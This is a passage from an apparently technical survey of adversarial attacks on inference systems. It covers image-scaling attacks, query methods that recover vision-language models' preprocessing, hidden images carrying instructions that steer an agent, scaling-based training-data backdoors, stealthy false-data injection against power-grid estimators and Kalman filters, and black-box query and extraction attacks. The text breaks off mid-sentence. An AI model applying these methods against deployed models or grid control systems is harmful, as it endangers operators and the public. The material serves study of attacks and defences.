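When the attacker guessed the right size, InceptionV3 recognised the hidden pictures about as often as it recognises any picture, so the classifier's ordinary errors accounted for almost every failure. When the attacker guessed the wrong size, the targeted attack never worked, but stray pixels from the hidden picture still halved VGG16's accuracy on the visible one. A wrong guess would therefore have partly worked for an attacker who wanted to cause any error at all.

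Lohn made one file that shows a sloth at full size, a shark at 299 pixels and a boat at 224. A few traces of the boat appear in the shark's belly, where the two sets of pixels overlapped. An attacker unsure which of two sizes a target uses could presumably hide the same picture at both, though this would mean altering more pixels.

### Finding out how the target scales its input

Few input sizes and scaling methods are in common use. The nine well-known networks listed in *Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) use only five input sizes: 32, 224, 227 and 299 pixels square, and 200 × 66 for a self-driving system. A few libraries supply nearly all the scaling code, and most systems use one of three methods (nearest-neighbour, bilinear or bicubic).

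Sometimes the attacker does not need to know the scaling method. Quiring and colleagues point out that TensorFlow and OpenCV, another common library, in effect use nearest-neighbour scaling whenever they shrink an image by an odd whole-number factor. With a factor of five, for example, the centre of each new pixel falls exactly on the centre of an old one, so bilinear scaling gives that old pixel all the weight. An attacker who can choose the size of his file can therefore make it an odd multiple of the target's input size.

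If the attacker can query the target, he can test his guesses. Lohn's results suggest a way to do this, because a hidden picture appears at the size it was built for and is unrecognisable at the other size. The attacker can prepare one file for each combination of size and method, hide a different object in each, and see which object the target identifies. Five sizes and three methods require fifteen files. If some combinations give the same answer, the difference between them matters little for the attack.

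An attacker targeting a vision-language model also has to discover how it processes images. The model cuts a picture into square patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers, and companies often keep the patch size and the resizing rules private. *Steal the Patch Size* (Hu, Bharadwaj et al., 2026) recovered both by asking models to count the cells in a 6 × 6 grid of coloured squares while varying the width of the cells. When the cell width is a whole multiple of the patch width, each patch contains a single colour. The edges of the cells then fall between patches, and the model loses its best cue for counting. Claude 3.7's accuracy dropped at cell widths of 28, 42, 56, 70 and 84 pixels, which implies patches 14 pixels wide. The same test gave 16 pixels for Qwen3-VL, an open model whose configuration anyone can check.

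GPT-4o showed no regular drops, which suggested that it first resizes every picture to one fixed size. Hu and colleagues then placed the grid in the corner of a larger blank canvas. Resizing scales the grid and the canvas together, so the drops should return, spaced at the canvas width times the patch width divided by the fixed size. On a canvas of 448 pixels the spacing was 14, which means that the fixed size is 32 patches across. That predicts spacings of 15, 16 and 17 on canvases of 480, 512 and 544 pixels, which they found. To find the fixed size, they resized test pictures in advance and checked which size left the model's answers most consistent. It was 512 pixels, so the patches are 16 pixels wide.

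One sweep through about 40 cell widths took about 48,000 queries, and GPT-4o needed a separate sweep for each canvas size. A sweep with a sixth as many queries is enough to show the pattern and costs roughly $10 to $50. The method would fail against a system that crops or resizes pictures unpredictably, and Hu and colleagues suggest random preprocessing as a defence.

### What the knowledge adds to an attack

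Hu and colleagues used what they had learned about the targets' preprocessing to improve a transfer attack. They used three open image encoders to compute changes of at most 8 steps per pixel, and counted an attempt as successful if the target reported the chosen content. On 1,000 pictures, the ordinary attack succeeded 78.5% of the time against GPT-4o and 13.5% against Claude 3.7. Versions that applied the target's own preprocessing to each picture while computing the changes succeeded 86.5% and 18.5% of the time.

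These gains of eight and five percentage points combine the effects of channel knowledge and a second change, because the new attacks were also designed to fail under the other model's preprocessing. The second change had a clear effect, since the attack built for GPT-4o worked on Claude only 4.5% of the time. Both targets were more than a year old when the paper appeared, although Claude 4.5 had the same blind spot at multiples of 14 pixels.

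The gains are small compared with Lohn's jump from 0.0% to 86.6% because a scaling attack only has to deliver an ordinary picture that any competent classifier will recognise. The changes that Hu and colleagues computed must also exploit the way the target encodes pictures, and accurate preprocessing cannot make up for surrogates that encode them differently. That is probably why more than four in five attempts on Claude failed even when the attacker knew its preprocessing.

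An attacker might also try to work without a model of the channel by altering the picture, reading the target's answer and keeping whatever changes help. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) applies this method to hidden pictures that carry instructions meant to steer an agent. Its abstract reports a success rate of 84.5% for feedback-driven scaling attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, compared with 32.1% for fixed ones.

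The evidence for that comparison is poor. The results section gives different figures, 87 and 91 successes in 100 trials for two search methods. It contains no test of a fixed attack that could have produced the 32.1%. The trials used 20 pictures and one model. For one of the search methods, the paper reports an average of 23 rounds but only 12 queries per attack, although each round requires an answer from the model. The attacks may not have worked through scaling. The search starts from random noise, never uses the scaling equations, and did about equally well with every scaling method (86% to 92%), whereas the success of a picture hidden on a particular grid should depend on the method. Feedback may well help an attacker who does not know the channel, but this paper gives no usable estimate of how much.

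### Cameras and physical objects

A camera adds more steps to the channel. Its sensor records raw values, and built-in software turns them into a colour picture by filling in missing colours, removing noise and correcting tones. Manufacturers often keep this software secret, so Li and Chen (2022), in *Adversarial RAW*, trained a surrogate for the channel instead of the classifier. They ran raw image patches through a processing program called OpenISP and trained a network to reproduce the resulting colour pictures. They then used the network's gradients to alter raw files so that the processed picture would turn into a different one after scaling.

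When Li and Chen ran the altered files through OpenISP itself, the classifier gave every one the hidden picture's label, with both scaling methods. Bicubic scaling, which uses more source pixels than nearest-neighbour scaling, required larger changes, and some slightly exceeded the limit they had set for a convincing disguise. The experiment supports the idea that an attacker can learn a fixed channel from examples. But they edited digital files, so no lens, lighting or viewing angle affected the changes before they reached the software.

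A sticker on a road sign reaches a car's camera from many distances and angles, in sun and in rain, and the attacker cannot choose which. A pattern computed for one view may stop working when the car moves a metre. The usual answer is expectation over transformation, a method that optimises the average result over many possible views. If τ is one transformation, such as a rotation combined with a change in brightness, and *D* is the attacker's distribution over transformations, he looks for the δ that minimises

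E[ℓ(*t*, τ(*x* + δ), *w*)], with τ drawn from *D*.

In each round of PGD, the attacker draws a batch of random transformations, computes the gradient for each and follows the average. A detail that helps when seen from the left but hurts when seen from the right cancels out. The resulting pattern tends to be larger and bolder, and it usually works less well from any one position than a pattern made for that position alone.

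*D* is the attacker's model of the channel, and it can be wrong. Suppose a finely detailed sticker fools a classifier in 95% of close-up frames but only 5% of distant ones, where the detail blurs away. A coarse sticker fools it in 60% of both. An attacker who expects 90% of frames to be close-ups chooses the fine sticker, because its expected success rate is 86%. If only 20% of frames are close-ups, the fine sticker succeeds in 23% of frames, while the coarse one would have succeeded in 60%. Preparing for too much variety can also lower the success rate. An attacker who assumes an even split expects the fine sticker to average 50% and chooses the coarse one. If every frame is then a close-up, the attack succeeds in 60% of frames instead of the 95% the fine sticker would have achieved.

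An attacker can also leave out a transformation that the target applies. The optimisation then doesn't favour patterns that survive that transformation, and he can't detect the omission from the average he calculates. The ordinary attack that Hu and colleagues used for comparison has a mild form of this problem, because it averages over generic variations (random crops and flips) but not over the resizing that the target performs. Researchers who design pictures to mislead people face the same difficulty, and some add the blur of the retina to their surrogates.

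### Making every pixel count

Scaling attacks depend on pixels that the scaling software doesn't use, so the defence is to use every pixel. Area averaging does this by replacing each block of pixels with its mean. When an image is reduced by a factor of four in each direction, each source pixel has a weight of one sixteenth. Suppose a block has a uniform brightness of 200 and the attacker wants the classifier to receive 50. Under nearest-neighbour scaling, he only has to darken one pixel by 150. Under area averaging, turning one pixel black lowers the mean by only 12.5. To reach 50, he has to darken the sixteen pixels by an average of 150, which would make the picture he meant to hide visible in the full-size file.

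Lohn tested a closely related repair, antialiasing, which also spreads the weight over a wide neighbourhood. It cut the rate at which InceptionV3 recognised the hidden picture from 86.6% to 0.3%, and the network labelled the visible picture correctly 82.1% of the time. The blurring lowered both networks' accuracy on unaltered photographs by about two percentage points. Antialiasing can also be orders of magnitude slower on large pictures, which may matter in real-time systems.

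Quiring, Klein and colleagues (*Adversarial Preprocessing*, 2020) traced the attacks to this unequal use of pixels. They studied a second repair, a filter that uses neighbouring pixels to rebuild those the scaling method will keep. They say their defence prevents every variant of the attack, and they tested it against attackers who knew about it. Kim and colleagues object that changing the scaling method can cause compatibility problems in existing systems, that averaging leaves faint traces of the altered pixels, and that rebuilding pixels lowers the quality of harmless pictures.

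More seriously, these repairs protect only the channel. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022) designed an attack that queries the whole system to search for changes that survive the scaling and the defence and mislead the classifier. They found most scaling defences ineffective against it. Averaging stops an attacker from delivering an arbitrary picture unseen, but he can still look for a small change that survives averaging and misleads this particular classifier, although he has to learn something about the inference rule to do so.

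### Detecting a hidden picture

Preventing an attack leaves no sign that anyone attempted it, which matters to people who collect training data. Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, used scaling to hide a small black square in training pictures so that a network would learn to associate the square with a chosen label. The attack worked as well as it did with a visible square, but a person checking the full-size pictures would have had trouble noticing the tampering.

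The early detectors shrank a picture, enlarged it again and compared the result with the original using simple statistics, such as the number of pixels at each brightness level. Quiring and Rieck found that these detectors missed the black square because most of the picture had not changed. When the attack blended a faint second picture into the whole image, the brightness comparison caught 94.5% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Matching the brightness levels in advance lowered the detection rate considerably.

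Quiring and colleagues' 2023 study tested a wider range of detectors. One group looks for peaks in the picture's frequency spectrum, which appear because the altered pixels lie on a grid. The defender can calculate where those peaks must fall from the picture's sizes before and after scaling. Another group repairs the pixels that scaling would keep and measures how much the picture changes. The study used 585 attacked and 585 ordinary photographs for each scaling method and library, with half of them reserved for calibration.

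When the attack replaced the whole picture, the best detector in each group was right at least 99.8% of the time. When it hid only a small black square, the best frequency detector was right 89.8% of the time and the best repair-based one 76.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The study also retested methods from *Decamouflage*, which Kim and colleagues had reported were 99.9% accurate and took under 174 milliseconds per picture. The *Decamouflage* method that compares shrunken and re-enlarged pictures was still 98.5% accurate on whole-picture attacks. The frequency method, which counts peaks anywhere in the spectrum, did no better than chance, because ordinary objects such as a car's radiator grille also produce peaks.

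The ranking reversed when the attacker knew about the detector. An attacker who added false peaks to the spectrum reduced one frequency detector's accuracy on whole-picture attacks from 100% to 62%. The hidden picture still worked 99% of the time, though the file lost some brightness and contrast. Quiring and colleagues argue that the repair-based detectors would withstand such an attacker, because he would also have to alter the neighbouring pixels, which would reveal the hidden picture. They base this on earlier tests of the same filters for prevention, and did not attack the detectors themselves. They concede that an attacker making small changes might escape detection by spreading his pattern over several of the regions the detector compares.

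## Targets that check whether their measurements agree

A state estimator, unlike an image classifier that receives a single picture, usually receives more measurements than it needs and can check them against each other. If one meter reports 100 megawatts (MW) entering a substation where nobody uses any power, and the meters on the outgoing lines add up to 60 MW, at least one reading is wrong. To deceive such a target, an attacker usually has to change several measurements at once, and the changes have to fit the target's model of how the measurements are related.

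### Estimating the state of a power grid

Most of this research concerns power grids. Engineers describe a grid as a set of buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The state, *x*, includes the phase angle at each bus, which is how far its alternating voltage runs ahead of or behind the voltage at a reference bus. Most control centres infer these angles from measured power flows. In the simplest model, the flow along a line is the difference between the phase angles at its two ends, multiplied by a constant for that line called its susceptance. All the measurements together, *z*, then satisfy

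*z* = *Hx* + *e*,

where the matrix *H* combines the map of the grid with the line constants, and *e* is the meters' random error.

The estimator uses weighted least squares to find the state that best fits the measurements. This method minimises the sum of the squared mismatches, with more weight given to accurate meters. With equal weights, the estimate is *x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*z*. The residual, *r* = *z* − *Hx̂*, is the part of the measurements that the estimate doesn't explain. Substituting for *x̂* gives *r* = *Sz*, where *S* = *I* − *H*(*H*ᵀ*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ. Multiplying by *S* removes everything in the measurements that could be produced by some state of the grid, so *SH* = 0.

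A large residual raises an alarm. *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System* (Teixeira, Dán and colleagues, 2010) describes a common test that divides each meter's residual by its normal spread and compares the largest result with a threshold. Another test adds up the squared residuals. For both tests, the operator sets the threshold to give a tolerable rate of false alarms. After an alarm, the software typically discards the meter with the largest scaled residual and estimates the state again.

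### Moving the estimate without raising the alarm

An attacker who adds false amounts, *a*, to the measurements changes the estimate by (*H*ᵀ*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*a* and the residual by *Sa*. If he chooses *a* = *Hc*, the estimate changes by exactly *c*, while the residual changes by *SHc* = 0. Lowering the threshold therefore does not help the operator. Liu, Ning and Reiter published this result in 2009, and researchers call the attack false data injection. Because *c* can be any vector, an attacker who knows *H* and controls all the meters can choose the false state freely (Bi and Zhang, 2016, *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid*).

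An attacker with an imperfect model uses an estimate, *H̃*, and adds *a* = *H̃c*. The residual then changes by *SH̃c*. Because *SHc* = 0, he can subtract it without changing anything, which gives

change in residual = *S*(*H̃* − *H*)*c*.

The disagreement an attacker causes among the measurements grows in proportion to the shift he attempts. Only the part of his error that no state of the grid could produce contributes to it.

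For example, suppose three equally accurate meters measure the same quantity. *H* is a column of three ones, and the estimate is the average of the readings. If σ is the typical error of one meter, an alarm that sounds when the sum of the squared residuals exceeds 9.21σ² gives false alarms 1% of the time. The last column below shows how far the attacker can move the estimate before his changes alone, without noise, bring the sum to that threshold.

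| Added to the three meters | Shift in the estimate | Change in the residual | Largest shift below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | (0, 0, 0) | No limit |
| (1, 1, 0.5) | 0.83 | (0.17, 0.17, −0.33) | 6.2σ |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.33 | (0.67, −0.33, −0.33) | 1.2σ |

The second attacker thinks the third meter responds half as strongly as it does. He can still move the estimate by about 6σ, more than ten times the average's ordinary error of 0.58σ. An attacker who changes only one meter can move the estimate by about twice the ordinary error. A wrong model therefore limits how far an attacker can move the estimate, and this limit shrinks as the meters become more accurate.

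An error in the overall scale of the attacker's model makes the attack less accurate but no easier to detect. If he thinks all three meters respond twice as strongly as they do, he adds (2, 2, 2), which moves the estimate by 2 instead of the intended 1 but doesn't change the residual. He does need the right proportions between the meters to avoid detection, whereas the attacker of the linear malware detector needed only the right signs for the weights.

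### A crude model against real control-centre software

Real grids are not linear, and their state changes all the time, so an attacker's *H* is always somewhat wrong. Teixeira and colleagues tested whether this error protects the target. They used commercial-grade control-centre software with a simulated network of 14 substations, 27 buses and 40 lines or transformers, and changed the measurements directly in the software's database. Their attacker used a very simple model that assumed equal voltages and zero phase angles everywhere, and ignored the grid's current state and the lines' electrical resistance.

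The target was the measured flow on a line between two substations, where the true value was −14.8 MW (the sign shows the direction). When the researchers changed only that measurement, the software accepted errors of up to 20 MW but detected and removed the false reading once the error exceeded 30 MW. The coordinated attack changed seven measurements at five substations. To add 100 MW to the target reading, the attacker had to raise another reading by 274 MW, from 40 to 314 MW.

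| Amount added (MW) | Shift in the software's estimate (MW) | Contingency warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 50 | 51.0 | 2 |
| 100 | 101.5 | 10 |
| 150 | 152.3 | 27 |

The bad-data test raised no alarm in any of these runs. When the researchers added 200 MW, the calculation failed to converge, so the software produced no estimate. An attack of 150 MW is more than half the line's nominal flow of 260 MW. The contingency warnings come from a separate program that uses the estimate to predict what would happen if equipment failed. They did not reveal the attack, but they might have led an operator to take unnecessary action.

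A crude model can be enough partly because many of its errors don't matter. Teixeira and colleagues prove, for the linear model, that an undetectable attack stays undetectable after a change in the line constants or the state, as long as the change doesn't affect the flow measurements that the attacker falsifies. So the attacker needs a good model of only the part of the grid where he is working. Their attacker had other advantages, though, including a detailed map, a list of the available meters and access to several substations.

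Few studies test attacks in conditions close to those of a working control room. Zacchia Lun, D'Innocenzo and colleagues (2016), in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, reviewed 118 studies of attacks and defences for computer-controlled physical systems. Research on power networks had the most realistic tests, but none of the studies supplied the materials needed to repeat its experiments. *Stealthy Deception Attacks Against SCADA Systems* (2017) reports tests on real controllers and operator screens in an electric company's laboratory. The attackers took over the connections between the controllers and the screens and displayed a false but consistent picture of the whole system. Every attack fooled the operator, whose manual actions then led to blackouts and possible equipment damage. A person judged whether the readings agreed, so the result supports the value of keeping false readings consistent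 but does not test the residual alarm.

### Attacking with part of the map

The attacker's knowledge helps only if he can alter enough meters' readings. *Subspace Methods for Data Attack on State Estimation* (Kim, Tong and Thomas, 2014) cites a theorem that an undetectable attack is possible exactly when the meters outside his control can't determine the whole state. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) proves a similar condition for individual parts of the state. If two different states would produce the same readings on all the protected meters, the attacker can substitute one for the other by changing only the readings of unprotected meters. In the three-meter example, protecting a single meter is enough to rule out an undetectable attack.

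In Teixeira and colleagues' network, an attacker could falsify about a third of the measurements undetected, each by changing three or four meters in total. Another third required changing six to ten. The rest required more than twenty or could not be falsified this way, because the software treats some quantities that follow from physical laws as fixed.

An attacker can choose which meters to falsify by dividing the grid into two regions. Suppose he wants to shift the phase angle of every bus in one region by the same amount. The angle differences between buses in that region don't change, so the flows between them don't either. Only the flows on lines that cross the region's border change, so he has to falsify only the meters on those lines and the meters that record the total power entering the grid at the buses on either end. Deka, Baldick and Vishwanath (2015), in *Jamming aided Generalized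 Data Attacks*, show that the smallest set of meters for an undetectable attack depends only on which buses and meters are connected, so the attacker can find it without knowing any line constants.

The attacker may still need some constants to decide how much to change each meter. If two lines with susceptances of 10 and 5 cross the border, he has to change their flows in the ratio of two to one. He doesn't need the constants of any other lines. Kim, Tong and Thomas describe an earlier proof that an attacker can build an undetectable attack if he knows the impedances (which determine the susceptances) of the lines that cross one such border.

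An attacker can sometimes avoid detection without knowing the susceptance of the line he targets. In one of Bi and Zhang's examples, a bus connects to the rest of the grid by a single line. One meter measures the flow on that line, and another at the neighbouring bus measures a total that includes it. If the attacker changes both readings by the same amount, they still agree. He needs the susceptance only to calculate how far the phase angle will appear to move.

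*One Breaker is Enough* (2015) considers an attacker who knows neither the current state nor any of the line constants. He falsifies the reported status of circuit breakers and jams some of the meters. The target builds its map of the grid from breaker statuses, so this attack corrupts the *H* that the target uses to check the remaining measurements.

### Learning the model from the measurements

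An attacker who can read the meters for long enough may not need a map. In the three-meter example, the readings rise and fall together as the quantity changes. An attacker who watches them will see that, apart from noise, they move along the direction (1, 1, 1), so adding equal amounts to all three looks normal. If the quantity stayed constant, he would see only noise and could not learn this.

Kim, Tong and Thomas apply the same idea to a whole grid. The measurements that some state could produce form a subspace, the column space of *H*, which an attacker can estimate from past readings. They prove that the attacker can use any set of vectors spanning this subspace to build an undetectable attack whenever one is possible. Under some conditions, the attacker needs to read only part of the grid's measurements. An earlier method also learned from readings, but it required access to every sensor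 and assumed that customers' demands were statistically independent and not normally distributed.

An attacker who knows only the subspace lacks some of the information in *H*. He knows how every meter reading will change, because he chooses the changes, but he can't calculate the phase angles that the target will infer from them. He can therefore choose the false value of a measured flow, but not of a quantity that only the estimator computes. Kim, Tong and Thomas tested their attacks on simulated grids of 14 and 118 buses. They report that the attacks, which they built from a linear model, also performed well against a nonlinear estimator, but they have no proof that this will always happen.

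In *Topology Learning Aided False Data Injection Attack without Prior Topology Information*, Higgins, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe an attacker who tries to recover the full model. He can read every measurement but doesn't know the line constants or which buses are connected. He first fits a rough linear model to the readings by regression, then refines it with a nonlinear method that network operators use to map their own grids. Before attacking, he runs state estimation with the learned model and checks the residual. If it is too large, he collects more data or chooses a region where the model fits better.

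This check gives the attacker a sign that his model is wrong before the target sees anything. In simulations of a 14-bus grid, about 80% of attacks avoided the alarm without the check. With it, the residual stayed below the alarm level throughout the test that Higgins and colleagues show. They used 720 sets of measurements in these tests but estimate that about 200 are enough for a grid of this size. Collecting that many at one set per minute takes three to four hours.

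Higgins and colleagues conclude that assuming a fully informed attacker is reasonable, because a few hours spent collecting readings is negligible compared with the time he needs to break into the system. This conclusion holds only for an attacker who can already read all the meters. Their evidence comes entirely from simulation, and they leave larger grids with changing layouts for future work. If the grid changes during those hours, either through normal operation or because the operator alters its parameters to spoil the attacker's model, the older readings reflect a different *H*.

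### Setting off the alarm on purpose

An attacker who can't reach enough meters to avoid the alarm may be able to exploit the target's response to it. Suppose he controls two of the three meters and adds 10σ to each. The residual changes by (3.3σ, 3.3σ, −6.7σ), which is far above the threshold. The software then discards the meter with the largest residual, which is the one he didn't alter. The remaining two agree, so the alarm stops, and the estimate has moved by 10σ.

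Kim, Tong and Thomas call this data framing. Deka and colleagues show that the attacker needs to falsify only just over half of the meters in a suitable cut. But he has to know more about the inference rule, including how the software chooses which readings to discard. Deka and colleagues also find that an attacker who can jam meters, even protected ones, can succeed when only one meter is open to falsification. They used simulated grids to test their methods for choosing which meters to attack.

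Zhou, Cisneros-Saldana and Xie (2018), in *False Analog Data Injection Attack Towards Topology Errors*, propose an attack that misleads the operator about the cause of an alarm. Operators sometimes have the wrong map of the grid, for instance because nobody reported that a breaker had opened. A wrong map produces a recognisable pattern of residuals around the affected line. The attacker falsifies flow measurements to create that pattern even though the map is correct. An operator who responds by changing the map will have a wrong model and a biased estimate. In a simulated 14-bus grid, about half of the 54 measurements were ones the attacker could not change, but the false state still came within 0.01 degrees of the one the attacker intended at every bus.

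### Targets that predict the next measurement

The estimators described so far treat each set of measurements separately. A drone's navigation system also has to use earlier readings, because its position changes and each reading is noisy. The standard method is the Kalman filter, which predicts the next state from a model of how the system moves, then compares the new reading with the predicted one. The difference between the two readings is called the innovation. The filter corrects its prediction by multiplying the innovation by a factor called the gain and adding the result. If the model is right and nobody interferes, the innovations are random, average zero and have a known spread, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to preserve these properties.

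Suppose a filter tracks a slowly drifting quantity with a gain of 0.5, and its innovations are typically about 1 in size. An attacker wants to move the estimate by 5. If he adds 5 to every reading from the start, the first innovation is off by 5, the next by 2.5 and the next by 1.25. If he instead raises the false amount by 0.05 at each reading, the innovations are never off by more than 0.1, and after 100 readings the estimate has moved by 4.95.

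A detector can use a likelihood ratio to test the innovations for a particular attack. If the innovations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the expected natural logarithm of this ratio is half the sum of the squared errors that the attack adds. It is 16.7 for the sudden attack, a typical ratio of about 17 million to 1, and 0.49 for the gradual one, or about 1.6 to 1. Even a detector designed for that exact gradual attack would get little evidence of it.

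Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems*, use this quantity to find the best compromise between damage and detectability. They work in continuous time, where the filter corrects its estimate constantly. For a single sensor, their measure of detectability is

½ E ∫ (*H*Δ + τ)² / σ² d*t*,

where τ is the false amount added to the reading, σ is the sensor noise, and Δ is the difference between the estimate of someone who knows about the attack and the estimate of the target, who doesn't. The damage is the expected cost to the target, which combines its distance from where it wants to be with the effort it spends on steering. The attacker minimises detectability minus λ times the damage, plus a charge for physically disturbing the system. When λ is zero, the best attack is to do nothing. As λ rises, the attacks do more damage and become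 easier to detect.

Zhou and Hu's attacker can push the system off course and falsify its sensors, subtracting the resulting displacement from the readings. If he calculates the displacement correctly, the innovations keep exactly the distribution they would have had without an attack. In the simulations, the true state moved visibly, but the target's estimate hardly changed because the falsified readings did not show the movement.

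Zhou and Hu also prove that if an attack is planned in advance and the system's dynamics are constant, falsifying the sensors alone always changes the distribution of the innovations. They therefore describe such attacks as always detectable. In practice, the change can be too small to detect in the time available, as in the gradual attack above.

The choice of detector makes a large difference. The classic chi-squared detector adds up the squared innovations over a period. In the example, the total over 100 readings would average 100 without the gradual attack and 101 with it, while random variation is about 14 in both cases. Zhou and Hu show that in continuous time this detector cannot detect such steady biases at all, because it measures how much the innovations fluctuate but not which way they drift. A likelihood-based detector uses the drift, but in practice the defender has to estimate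 the attack before calculating the likelihood ratio.

The numerical results come only from simulations of one- and two-dimensional systems, which used 25,000 runs to estimate damage and detectability. In the one-dimensional system, an attacker who adjusted his pushes in response to the readings did more damage than one who planned everything in advance. Both attackers did more damage and were harder to detect than random noise or a sine wave, although these are weak baselines. The target used an ordinary filter that made no allowance for an attack. Filters designed to tolerate corrupted readings might have done better.

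Zhou and Hu also assume that the attacker knows the system's dynamics completely, so they don't measure how a wrong model would affect the attack. The effect should resemble that in the power grid. If the attacker expects his push to move a vehicle by 10 metres and subtracts 10 from its position readings, but the vehicle actually moves by 11, the remaining metre appears in the innovations. He could reduce this error by pushing less, but he would then do less damage.

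In a final simulation, the target learned exactly what the attacker had done in each round and adjusted its control to compensate. The attacker then calculated a new attack against the adjusted target. The target recovered some of its losses each time, but both the attacks and the target's costs grew from round to round, with no sign that the two sides would settle into a stable pattern.

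## Learning about the target by querying and watching it

An attacker who has no copy of the target can still study it from outside. A company's image classifier will label any picture a customer uploads, so the attacker can send it pictures and record the labels. He can't query a radar, but he can watch how it responds to what it infers. Both kinds of evidence improve his guess at the inference rule, *ĝ*, and sometimes his guess at the observation channel, *ĉ*.

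A classifier may return a score for every class, scores for the few most likely classes, or only a label. Suya and colleagues consider the detail of these answers separately from the number of queries the attacker can make. Fees, rate limits and the risk that the defender will notice a long run of similar pictures may limit an attacker to a few hundred queries. But if a company ships its model to customers inside encrypted hardware, the owner of the device can query the model without limit but cannot read its parameters. The author of a malicious program may get no answers at all from the filter the program has to pass.

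### Estimating a gradient from scores

Projected gradient descent needs the gradient of the loss. An attacker who sees the scores can calculate the loss from them, so he can measure the gradient by changing the input slightly and querying again. This method, called finite differences, estimates the slope for one pixel value as

∂ℓ/∂*x*ᵢ ≈ [ℓ(*x* + *he*ᵢ) − ℓ(*x* − *he*ᵢ)] / 2*h*,

where *h* is a small number and *e*ᵢ changes only the *i*-th value. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a single gradient takes 301,056 queries, and the attack needs a new gradient in every round.

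Later attacks save queries by changing all the values at once in a random direction, *u*. The difference between the two answers gives the slope along *u*, and the attacker averages the results over *n* directions:

∇ℓ ≈ (1/*n*) Σ *u*ⱼ [ℓ(*x* + *hu*ⱼ) − ℓ(*x* − *hu*ⱼ)] / 2*h*.

If the entries of each *u* are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, the cosine between this estimate and the true gradient is about √(*n*/(*n* + *d*)), where *d* is the number of values. For the picture above, 100 queries, or 50 directions, give a cosine of 0.018. The attacker can raise it by searching fewer dimensions. Changing the picture only in uniform blocks of 16 × 16 pixels leaves 588 values to adjust, and the same 100 queries then give a cosine of 0.28 with the part of the gradient that such changes can represent.

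According to Suya and colleagues, attacks that use the full set of scores find many untargeted errors in fewer than 100 queries. Some of the most efficient try one random change at a time, keeping it if the scores move in the right direction, instead of estimating a gradient. This random search tends to work better when the attacker has a fixed perturbation budget, especially an ℓ∞ budget, while gradient estimates work better when the attacker wants the smallest change that succeeds.

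### Searching with labels alone

A small change to a picture usually leaves its label the same, so an attacker who sees only labels learns nothing about the slope at most points. He has to work at the decision boundary, where a small change does alter the label. To make a classifier label a sloth as a shark, he can start from a real photograph of a shark and work back towards the sloth:

1. Blend the two pictures, and halve the interval repeatedly to find the blend at which the label switches.
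2. Change that blend slightly in many random directions, and record which changes keep the label "shark".
3. Average the directions, with a minus sign for those that lose the label. The result points into the region that the classifier labels "shark".
4. Take a step that way, blend towards the sloth again until the label is about to switch, and repeat.

The picture gradually looks more like the sloth while the label stays "shark". In the first step, ten halvings locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance between the two pictures.

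Suppose an attacker can freely set the four input values of the linear malware detector described earlier, which has weights of 0.5, −1, 2 and −0.5. If he sees scores, he can recover every weight with five queries, one for the original file and one after a change to each value. If he sees only whether the alarm sounds, he can use about ten queries to find a point just on the harmless side of the boundary, then raise each value slightly, one at a time. The alarm sounds only if that value's weight is positive. After about fourteen queries he knows the signs of all four weights, which is all he needs when the budget limits each value separately.

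Image classifiers have curved boundaries and far more inputs. Suya and colleagues compared targeted attacks on a classifier that returned its top label and that label's score, with a limit of 100,000 queries. That many queries would cost roughly $125 to $625 at the price of Hu and colleagues' patch-size queries.

Suya and colleagues adapted a random-search attack to use the top score, and it did much better than the best earlier method for this setting. But a label-only attack, which ignored the score, mostly did better still. An attacker can always ignore the score, so this result suggests that researchers had not yet found a good way to use it. The survey by Suya and colleagues, which covers work up to 2023, includes only one attack designed for partial scores, although many commercial services return them.

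### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

An attacker who searches by query has to start again with each new picture. He can instead use the target's outputs to copy it, a method called model extraction. He collects or generates a set of inputs, records the target's output for each, and trains a surrogate to produce the same outputs. He can then compute attacks on the surrogate without further queries. When an attack fails against the target, he adds that input and the target's output to the surrogate's training data.

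The target's answers help less when the attacker could have guessed them. In the PDF experiment of Biggio and colleagues, training on the true labels worked about as well as training on the target's answers. Querying should help more when the attacker does not know which classes the target uses, as with the hospital system that grades pain. Scores also make better training data than labels, since scores of 51% for "wolf" and 48% for "husky" show that a picture is close to the boundary between the two.

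Many attacks combine a surrogate with queries. The surrogate can supply a promising starting point or narrow the directions worth trying, and the target's answers can help the attacker fine-tune the surrogate or decide how much weight to give each of several surrogates. Suya and colleagues warn that some papers compare an attack that uses surrogates with older attacks that do not. They gave one of the older attacks surrogates too, and this overturned a newer paper's claim to have outperformed it.

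### Working out beliefs from actions

A radar that tracks a drone may move its beam or change its signal based on its estimate of the drone's position. In *How to Calibrate your Adversary's Capabilities?*, Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy (2019) study what the drone's operator can learn from these responses. They call the radar the adversary, but in this report the radar is the target and the operator is the attacker.

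Their simplest version is a hidden Markov model. The drone's state, *x*, takes one of a fixed number of values and changes at random, and *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability that it moves from state *i* to state *j*. The target cannot see the state. It receives a reading, *y*, and *B*ᵢᵧ is the probability of reading *y* in state *i*, so the matrix *B* describes the accuracy of the sensor. The target's belief, π, is a list of probabilities, one for each state. After each reading it becomes

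πₖ = diag(*b*ᵧ)*P*ᵀπₖ₋₁ / (**1**ᵀdiag(*b*ᵧ)*P*ᵀπₖ₋₁),

where *b*ᵧ is the column of *B* for that reading and **1** is a column of ones. The target first predicts how the state may have changed, which is *P*ᵀπₖ₋₁. It then multiplies each state's probability by the probability of the reading in that state, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Inverse filtering runs this calculation from the other side. The attacker knows the true states, because he controls the drone, and he sees the target's actions, but he does not see its readings. He keeps a probability, αₖ(π), for each belief that the target might hold. When he sees the next action, *a*, he updates it to

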